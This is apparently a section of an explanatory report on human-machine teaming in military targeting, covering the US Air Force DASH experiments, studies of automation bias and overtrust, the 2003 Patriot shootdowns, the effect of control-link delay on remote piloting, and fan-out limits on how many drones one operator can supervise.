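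MASAI showed that the team beat the existing human procedure, but it did not test whether the team beat the software alone, because no group of women was assessed only by the software. Other medical studies have compared humans, AI and the two together. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment in which pathologists with an algorithm's help were more accurate than either the pathologists or the algorithm alone, but also notes studies in which assistance brought no improvement. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Both the average expert with AI and the AI alone did better than the average expert without AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the expert.

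Breast screening resembles targeting in one important way, because people are looking for something rare in both, but it is otherwise a much easier problem. Biopsies and later examinations show who was right, so hospitals can measure and correct errors, whereas an army may never learn what was in a truck it destroyed. A false alarm in screening leads first to another test, while one in targeting can kill someone before anyone has looked again. Screening software also doesn't have to deal with an enemy that uses camouflage and decoys to defeat it.

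### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been testing human-machine teams on military decisions in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers build software alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces using radar and other data. They then try the software in a simulated battle. Nearly all the published results come from Air Force announcements and officials' remarks.

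In the first event, in April 2025, software had to work out which responses to something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable, whether attack, rescue or resupply. Four company teams and one Air Force team wrote tools for American and Canadian battle managers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. An official said that its errors were "on par with human error".

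The battle managers always worked without the software first and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Having half of them start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

DASH 2, in July, dealt with the next step, choosing the best available weapon for a target already identified. Six company teams and one military team took part. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. According to the announcement, one change to an algorithm, which nobody had yet made, "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations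 from 70% to more than 90%.

Reviewing 6,000 solutions in an hour would allow about half a second for each, so the tools ranked them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), by a reporter who watched part of the event, describes battle managers choosing from a ranked list, often with the software's reasons beside each entry. One said a task that had taken about ten minutes went much faster. Another said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. A person using a ranked list judges only the few options at the top, so the ranking matters as much as the options.

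Major General Robert Claude, the US Space Force's representative on the team that leads DASH, gave a more cautious account of DASH 2 in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software came up with ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators came up with three in 16 minutes, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he described the software matching a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future, though he thought later versions would take the weather into account.

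The official figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Ten plans against three is about a threefold increase, not a thirtyfold one. The officials may have been counting different things or averaging over different tools. The figures suggest that the software was much faster, but they don't establish by how much.

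In DASH 3, in September, six company teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators to prepare whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route to a target together with the refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences it would need. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the plans from the best machine were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

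That comparison sets the best machine against typical people and doesn't include a score for a team. One battle manager said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people had something to add. But the announcement doesn't show whether people's revisions improved the machine's plans.

The person's contribution would be hard to detect from the percentage of viable plans anyway. Suppose the best machine proposes 100 plans, 97 of them sound, and a reviewer correctly accepts 90% of sound plans. The reviewer will reject about ten good plans and can catch at most three bad ones. The review may still be worthwhile, because the software can replace a rejected plan in a minute and a bad plan can get people killed, but the percentage doesn't account for either fact.

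The human operators were trained, but they may have scored low because the scenarios called for skills outside their usual work. At DASH 2, which included warships, satellites and cyber tools, a battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. If DASH 3 was similar, the software may have supplied knowledge that the operators had never had. That is a real benefit, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how software and operators compare on familiar tasks.

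The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had led the software to make mistakes in DASH 2. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the software had overcome that kind of mistake. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, during the event.

The larger omission is harm to civilians. Battle managers consider risk to civilians when choosing a weapon, according to DefenseScoop, and the software in DASH 1 had to follow rules of engagement. Yet the published scores cover speed, the number of options and whether a plan would work. A plan to destroy the ammunition truck in the farmyard could do well on these measures and still kill the family in the farmhouse. DASH 2 also began after someone had identified the target, so it did not test target identification, when an attacker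 is most likely to mistake a villager's truck for a military one.

Later events combined the separate tools. In May 2026, three programs from different companies worked in sequence. The first identified and categorised objects, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and the third produced plans. A battle manager said his team could now do five or six tasks in the time one had taken, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way and gave no accuracy figures. Accuracy matters more in such a chain, because a mistake by the first program can pass through the others. If each program were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers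 also collected data on operators' workload at a further event, which the Air Force announced in September 2026.

### Experiments closer to identifying a target

A direct test of the centaur claim would compare soldiers, target-recognition software and the two together on the same scenes, including decoys and civilians, and would count false alarms and misses separately. Military researchers have more often tested only whether an aid helps the soldier. When the US Air Force began laboratory tests of automatic target recognisers after a demonstration in 1993, the original plan was to compare the devices with one another, not with people. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers looked for simulated human targets in a virtual environment, with and without automatic detection. The aid detected one type of target better than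 another, so its highlighting also gave soldiers a hint about who a figure was.

Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a thesis on identifying battlefield vehicles, notes that earlier meta-analyses found a threshold of about 70% reliability, above which automation tends to help people and below which it tends to hinder them. Monfort warns that this figure averages many different kinds of study and needs more examination before anyone applies it to targets. The threshold also doesn't show whether a person using the aid does better than the aid alone. A single reliability figure can mislead when targets are rare. The machine in the earlier worked example classifies about 95% of objects correctly, well above the threshold, yet most of its flags are wrong.

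Face matching is a civilian task that closely resembles target identification. A person decides whether two photographs show the same face, sometimes with a recognition program's verdict to consult. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes two experiments in which most people became more accurate with a simulated program's help, but the average person still did worse than the program would have done alone. Those who thought more highly of the program did better. This is to be expected when the program is more accurate than most of its users, and it means that people can score higher on a test of overall accuracy by giving up their own judgement.

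Time pressure makes the comparison more relevant to combat. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people did worse when they had to hurry, and the program helped them most when they had the least time. But they were consistently less accurate than the program alone. They overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its errors, even though the experimenters had truthfully told them how accurate it was. Telling operators a system's error rate may therefore not be enough to make them good reviewers.

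*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified airport screeners with novices, with and without a diagnostic aid. The aid clearly improved the novices' detection but made no measurable difference to the professionals, who were much better to begin with. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about using trials on students or crowdworkers to predict how an aid will affect trained analysts' performance.

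In an experiment with simulated drones, the comparison between human-machine teams and the AI alone depends heavily on which cases the researchers count. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) tested groups of people who made decisions in virtual reality under a high workload, with cues from an AI. When the cue was correct, majority votes were right 91.72% of the time in groups of two and 99.00% in groups of eight, and the larger groups did better than their best individual member. But anyone who followed the AI every time in these cases would have made no mistakes.

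## When does human approval stop being an independent check?

Human approval stops being an independent check when the reviewer's decision depends more on the machine's proposal than on their own look at the evidence. In the false-alarm formula, this raises the chance that the person accepts a machine's error. The usual explanation is automation bias, in which people treat a machine's output as a shortcut and stop looking for other evidence. An officer may approve a strike on a villager's truck because the software flagged it, or overlook a mortar crew because the software flagged nothing.

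Ordinary features of targeting can make human approval less independent. Officers usually see the software's answer first. An officer who opens a video clip of a truck labelled "probable ammunition carrier" looks for crates that might hold shells, and may well find some. If the clip were unlabelled, the same officer would have to work out what the truck was doing. Time pressure adds to the effect, because agreeing is quicker than finding reasons to disagree.

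People also become less watchful when a machine has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the worked example, nearly three-quarters of the machine's flags were wrong, so a reviewer would get constant practice at rejecting bad ones. If better software got only one flag in 200 wrong, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would see about one error in a working day.

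Human approval can stop being an independent check for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's psychology. If the software selects the clip, and the clip starts after a farmer has loaded the truck with apples, even a careful officer can't see the mistake. Kahn and colleagues also point out that procedures may call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. In that case, whoever wrote the procedures is at fault.

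### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up a judgement they have already made. Participants in a simulated drone campaign had to kill enemies and spare civilians. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a tilde meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants said which mark it had carried and how confident they were.

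A robot then gave its opinion. It had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decision was theirs. It didn't actually process the images, but agreed with them in half the rounds and disagreed in the rest, whatever the right answer was. Participants then identified the target again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes.

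In the first experiment, 135 students changed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72.1% on their first answers but fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults did the task online. They changed their answers in 67.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The participants were usually right and the robot disagreed at random, so most of its objections were wrong.

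The robot's appearance made little difference. Students changed their minds as often for a projection as for a life-sized machine in the room. Online, participants changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a device that showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. The result is therefore relevant to ordinary software with a screen.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants who deferred to the robot had been only about 50% confident in their first answer, compared with about 66% for those who kept theirs, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Participants never learned which answers were right. A partner that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the participant's, would have disagreed with a typical student in about four of the 12 rounds, while the random robot disagreed in six. Few people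 could tell a useless adviser from an excellent one on that evidence, and an officer who never learns what was in the trucks would have the same trouble.

The results don't give an error rate for military crews, because the participants had no relevant training and the task tested their memory of symbols flashed over photographs. Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real threat detection. An analyst who can replay a video has better grounds for keeping an initial judgment despite contrary advice. The participants were also less willing to give up an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that bad advice might more easily lead people to call off a strike than to launch one.

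### Does experience with AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents used set features to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and this source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random.

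Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Holding other factors constant, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of rounds. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make soldiers rely on it more, and further training could then make them rely on it less.

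The curve has several limitations. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The task was also so hard for the public that respondents had good reason to take advice. On average, they got 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced about 50%.

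A later study by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin suggests that soldiers and civilians perform differently on this task. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that the public could stand in for soldiers, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on a task like this. For the later study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

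So results from the public probably overstate how often trained people follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on technology and decision-making may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this. The cadets volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common. Once the researchers controlled for group, neither the index of AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also students earning a little course credit, and they faced none of the fatigue or danger of a crew at war.

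### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Trained crews were working under those conditions in the two Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American system of radars, computers and launchers that defends against aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, as the jet began its descent. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight towards them. They checked for a reply from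 a transponder, the device that identifies friendly aircraft, and got none. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The software had already used the lack of a transponder reply as one of the characteristics by which it recognised hostile missiles, so the transponder check gave the crew little new information, though it looked like separate evidence. They needed information from elsewhere, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft and lacked the codes for a simpler transponder check that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

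The British inquiry criticised the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered types from around the world and was much broader than the known Iraqi threat required. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

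After this, commanders tried to add a human check, a "second look" before each engagement. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how it failed. Batteries left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

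The procedure formally included a second look, but the officer used it without knowing or remembering that his order would launch a missile. A control that means "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another can't serve as an approval, even if the person giving the order is alert.

Investigators disagreed about what was to blame. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed its procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

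The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, criticised the transponder system, the poor sharing of data among air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of fighting, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a tiny false-alarm rate could produce a shootdown.

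Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the failure to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but operators' training and procedures never reflected this. Apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had strengthened the habit of trusting the system, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley named automation bias as a cause but warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had done what the Army taught them to do. The crews had little time, little outside information and instructions to trust the system, so we can't tell from these incidents how much psychology alone contributed.

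### Rejecting good advice

Teaching crews to distrust the machine would create the opposite danger. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one. Researchers call the tendency to reject sound automated advice "algorithm aversion."

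Surveys suggest that future American officers are open to AI but wary of it. More of the West Point cadets surveyed disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points. Among the young civilians surveyed, those who agreed were ahead by about 27 points. The cadets were also more worried than the civilians that AI is dangerous, but more likely to say that it has many beneficial uses. Kahn and colleagues describe similar attitudes in earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which some military groups trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it.

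People seem to distrust machines more when the question is a moral one. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, gave some participants advice from a robot and others advice from a human. People in the robot group often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them said they had followed the advice blindly, though people's accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence of what swayed them. An officer who rejects a machine's advice on whether a strike is worth the risk to a family might still accept its report that the truck outside their house is carrying shells, and so base the moral judgement on something nobody has checked.

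It is harder to measure how often people wrongly reject advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them better at accepting good advice. But the 45% probably overstates the problem, because they counted people as rejecting correct advice whenever they kept their first answer. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the 524 expected if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). Many of those cadets would already have had the right answer and no reason to change it.

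### What might keep the check independent

A common proposal is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. The idea remains a proposal for lethal decisions, and their own results show its limits, since their participants judged first and then changed their minds. A stronger version would keep the first judgement on record and send any disagreement to a second person, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, but the evidence for that procedure comes from simulations outside war.

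The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. In the aircraft experiments, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was "extensively tested" as when it was still in testing, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. Holbrook's participants were still swayed after a general warning, in which the robot described itself as fallible. A separate estimate for each target might be more useful because it would point the reviewer to the doubtful trucks, but none of these experiments included one. It also wouldn't help with a good decoy, which the software might misclassify with high confidence.

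Planted test cases would let an army measure independence directly. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. A targeting staff could similarly mix known false alarms into the software's list and count how many the reviewer approved, with safeguards to ensure that no approval of a test case led to a strike, though this proposal is untested for strike approval. If a reviewer approved 16 out of 20, the reviewer's true rate of approving false alarms would very probably be above half. The independent reviewer in the worked example would approve about two. The test would be informative only if the planted errors resembled those the software makes, and they would not include an enemy's new deception.

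The evidence for training is the most encouraging, but it is inconclusive. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from military education, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot operators to question the system's classifications and gave them exercises based on the shootdowns. By 2017, according to Hawley, it still had not lengthened training substantially, and similar incidents recurred in tests when events did not go as planned. The Defense Science Board had recommended exercises containing "unbriefed surprises". Hawley likewise wanted training built around hard cases, and operators who stayed in their jobs long enough to become experts. A general who asked him to investigate the shootdowns had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubted that even such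 training and experience would make people reliable monitors of a system that seldom fails.

The remaining remedy is to limit the pace of review, by capping the number of proposals per reviewer or setting a minimum time for each. Respondents in Horowitz and Kahn's survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with better-hidden features, so they don't isolate the effect of haste. The Tornado case is more direct evidence, since the British inquiry thought a delay would probably have corrected the classification. If the symbol had been a real missile, though, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

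After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units fired no more missiles during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never really tested. Hawley thought that waiting for permission would often have taken too long against ballistic missiles, and he accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo. A time limit is much easier to apply when the target is a truck parked in a farmyard, because an officer can often spend ten minutes looking for a second source before approving the strike.

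## How does telepiloting work, and how many weapons can one person direct?

A remotely piloted vehicle can keep a camera on a parked truck while an officer takes ten minutes to decide about it. Telepiloting works as a loop. The camera films the truck, a radio or satellite link carries the picture to the operator's screen, the operator judges what it shows and moves a control, and the link carries the command back to the vehicle, which acts on it. Transmission takes time in each direction, so the operator is judging a scene that has already changed a little, and it changes a little more before the command arrives.

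### A large aircraft and a small drone

Two very different weapons use this loop. The Reaper is an American missile-carrying aircraft about the size of a light passenger plane. Crews in the United States fly it over other continents. A first-person-view drone is small enough to carry under one arm. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's nose, and flies it into the target. The figures below for the small drone are typical, but models vary a good deal.

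| | Satellite-controlled aircraft | First-person-view drone |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Wherever the satellite reaches and the fuel lasts | Roughly 10 to 20 km |
| Delay over the full loop | About 0.5 to 2 seconds | Usually a tenth of a second or less |
| Picture | Steady zoom and infrared views from several kilometres away | Wide and often grainy, clearer as the drone gets close |
| Time over the target | Many hours | Minutes |
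| People watching | Crew, analysts, troops on the ground, sometimes commanders and lawyers | Pilot, perhaps a companion, perhaps a headquarters using a second drone |

Without a satellite, the horizon limits the radio link. An Air Force plan (hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists) for the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, puts that limit at about 100 nautical miles (185 km). With a satellite, the crew and anyone else who receives the video can be on the other side of the world. SatNews (2009) reported that each patrol needed three people in the United States and a landing crew near the front. In *Remotely piloted aircraft fuel demand for satellite bandwidth*, Jean describes the video also going to intelligence centres and ground forces.

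All this video has to share limited satellite capacity. In a research paper for the US Air Force's staff college, Baghal wrote that sensors had improved faster than the satellite links that carry their data. A crew may therefore see less than the camera can record.

Trees and houses block the small drone's radio signal as it drops towards the ground, so the video may break up just as the pilot gets close enough to see who is in the yard.

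### How far a car moves in two seconds

A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to it and back down. The video reaches the pilot through the satellite and the command returns the same way, so distance alone adds about half a second to the loop. Compressing the video, sending it through ground networks and displaying it add more delay. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the usual delay at 0.25 to 1 second each way, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the whole loop.

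A car travelling at 54 km/h moves 15 metres during a one-second delay and 30 metres during a two-second delay. An operator who steered a weapon at the car on the screen would hit the road behind it. Aiming ahead of the car works if it keeps the same speed, but not if it turns into a side street.

Delay also means that anyone calling off a strike must do so earlier. In the Kosovo incident, the officer used a radio link to a nearby aircraft to turn his weapon away from the church with three seconds left. With a delay of one second each way, transmission would have taken two of those seconds, leaving one for him to recognise the church and for the weapon to change course.

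Satellites in low orbit are close enough to remove most of the half-second delay caused by distance, but they don't remove processing time. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, flew one with a low-orbit control link in December 2022, according to its *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* (2023).

Thirtyacre tested how delay affects fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator. Each of 29 pilots flew 12 short dogfights against a computer-controlled opponent, with a round-trip delay of between zero and 1.25 seconds. They scored 1 for ending up directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 for ending up directly in front of it. A delay of a quarter of a second made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and 0.47 in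 those that began at low speed. In preliminary tests, pilots with delays of 1.5 seconds or more had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

The fastest satellite loop is therefore twice as long as the delay that did no harm, and the slowest is longer than the one at which pilots lost control. These limits don't apply directly to a Reaper crew, because circling over a farm is far easier than a dogfight. But the experiment also found that as the delay grew, pilots spent most of their time working out which way they were pointing and correcting it, and only occasionally observed the opponent. This could matter over a farm too, because an operator who is struggling to steer has less attention for watching the barn door.

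### What the machine has to do

Any correction needed faster than the loop allows must be made on the vehicle. Thirtyacre recommends automating airspeed and showing the pilot where the aircraft is predicted to be once a command takes effect. On the Reaper, flight software keeps the aircraft steady between the pilot's commands. To follow a moving car with the camera, the operator marks the car, and tracking software on the aircraft keeps the camera pointed at it, correcting many times a second. The operator has to notice if the software switches to a different car, and sees the switch only after the delay.

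The US Air Force originally dealt with delay during take-off and landing by using more people. U.S. Air Forces Central describes a crew near the war zone that launched and landed Predators by direct radio, and handed them to a crew in the United States once they were airborne. Software can now handle take-off and landing. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch and Recovery Capability for MQ-9B* reports six automatic take-offs and landings over a satellite link, and lists smaller crews as one advantage.

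A person can still judge whether the truck is carrying shells despite a two-second delay, because the truck is parked and the crates will look the same. Delay matters much more when the person needs to stop a strike already under way. A first-person-view pilot has almost no delay and can correct the drone's course by hand until the end of the flight, if the video doesn't cut out.

### What distance gives the decision, and what it takes away

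The main benefit of distance is that it keeps the pilot out of danger. A soldier who meets the truck on the road may shoot because waiting to find out what it carries could be fatal. A Reaper crew can wait, because if the truck turns out to be armed, they risk only the aircraft. Pilots of small drones are less protected, because they are often within range of the enemy's drones and artillery, and the enemy looks for them.

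A crew in no danger can also watch for a long time. Over several hours they might see the truck arrive and who unloads it, and learn when the family goes indoors. When one shift ends, another can take over while the aircraft stays in place. A small drone's battery lasts minutes, so its pilot usually relies on another drone or someone else's report to know what happened earlier.

Other people can also advise the crew. An analyst might recognise the crates, and a lawyer might ask how close the farmhouse is. But if everyone is watching the same video, they may all make the same mistake. The model by Amin and colleagues suggests that the most useful adviser has different information, such as a soldier on the ground who can see the other side of the barn.

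Finally, a crew can replay a recording before deciding, and investigators can study it afterwards. Recordings could also give reviewers the feedback that the participants in Holbrook's experiments never had. But a recording shows only what the camera was pointing at, and a drone that explodes on its target can't film the aftermath.

The clearest drawback of telepiloting is the narrow view. From 6 kilometres away, a camera with a two-degree field of view shows an area about 210 metres wide. If the image is 1,280 pixels wide, a half-metre crate spans only about three pixels. Zooming in to half a degree increases that to about 12 pixels but narrows the view to about 52 metres. The operator can then study the crate but may no longer see the road, or a child walking along it. A second camera would help, but someone would have to watch its feed.

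Video from the air normally has no sound, so remote crews can't hear an argument or a mortar firing behind a barn. They also lose most of the local context. Someone in the village might know that farmers take apples to market on Tuesdays in crates like the ones in the video, but a crew on another continent would have to learn this from somebody else, or might not know to ask.

Long watches are also tiring. Crews learn the pattern of life in a farmyard by watching hours of mostly uneventful video, and they must still be alert when something changes. Working from a distance gives them more time to judge but does not ensure that they use it well.

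### The fan-out formula

To get more of this careful watching, an armed force has to train more pilots or have each pilot direct more vehicles. The second option relies on some of the same techniques as coping with delay. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot waiting for a slow link is in much the same position as one whose operator is busy elsewhere. Software that lets a robot follow a route by itself helps in both cases.

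Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's independence by its neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They compare this with the effort that each interaction takes, most simply measured as time. The share of the operator's attention that one robot needs is

*interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)*

Fan-out, the number of vehicles that one person can direct without neglecting any of them, is 1 divided by that share:

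*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 60 seconds and then needs a new instruction that takes 10 seconds to give. While it searches, the operator can instruct six others, so the fan-out is seven. If each interaction is instead a 30-second check of a possible target, the operator has time for only two others, and the fan-out is three. A two-minute check, like the one in the earlier worked example, gives a fan-out of 1.5, which in practice means one drone. The neglect time of a drone that a pilot steers by hand is close to zero, so the fan-out is again one.

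These numbers are upper limits. In the example, an operator with seven drones is busy every second and has no time to phone someone about the truck. The formula also uses averages, but targets may appear together. If three of the seven drones each find something at the same moment, and each find takes 30 seconds to check, the operator spends 90 seconds on them. By then, at least some of the other four have waited longer than the 60 seconds they can manage alone.

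Olsen and Goodrich add that interactions take longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Beyond some point, adding robots doesn't help, because they get in each other's way or have nothing left to do.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated how many robots people could manage. The paper's own model separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The bigger the gap between the two, the further the operator falls short of the maximum number of robots they could manage. An operator who trusts the robot too little wastes time checking it, and one who trusts it too much may leave it stuck.

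A weapon's neglect time, and therefore its fan-out, depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone that can search for a minute without getting lost has a neglect time of 60 seconds for navigation. If it is diving at a farmyard where a child might appear, and the operator has to be able to call it off, its neglect time is close to zero. The same drone can have a fan-out of seven during the search and one during the attack.

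### One person and a hundred robots

The largest field test of these limits came from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied one team's final exercise, in November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell where the US Army trains. The robots were cheap wheeled vehicles and small drones. A "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset sent them to search buildings, find a high-value target and secure it.

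The commander gave orders without steering any of the vehicles. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the study, Adams compared the job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it. A command such as "surveil this building" went to software that chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Drones with low batteries could request replacements and fly home. A play that takes a minute to prepare and sends out 30 vehicles needs only two seconds of the commander's attention per vehicle, which is how one person can direct 100 vehicles.

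Two commanders, who had both helped develop the system, took turns. During 12 shifts they wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these data to estimate their workload every five seconds. The average estimate was about 47, on a scale where 60 or more meant overload. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) showed overload.

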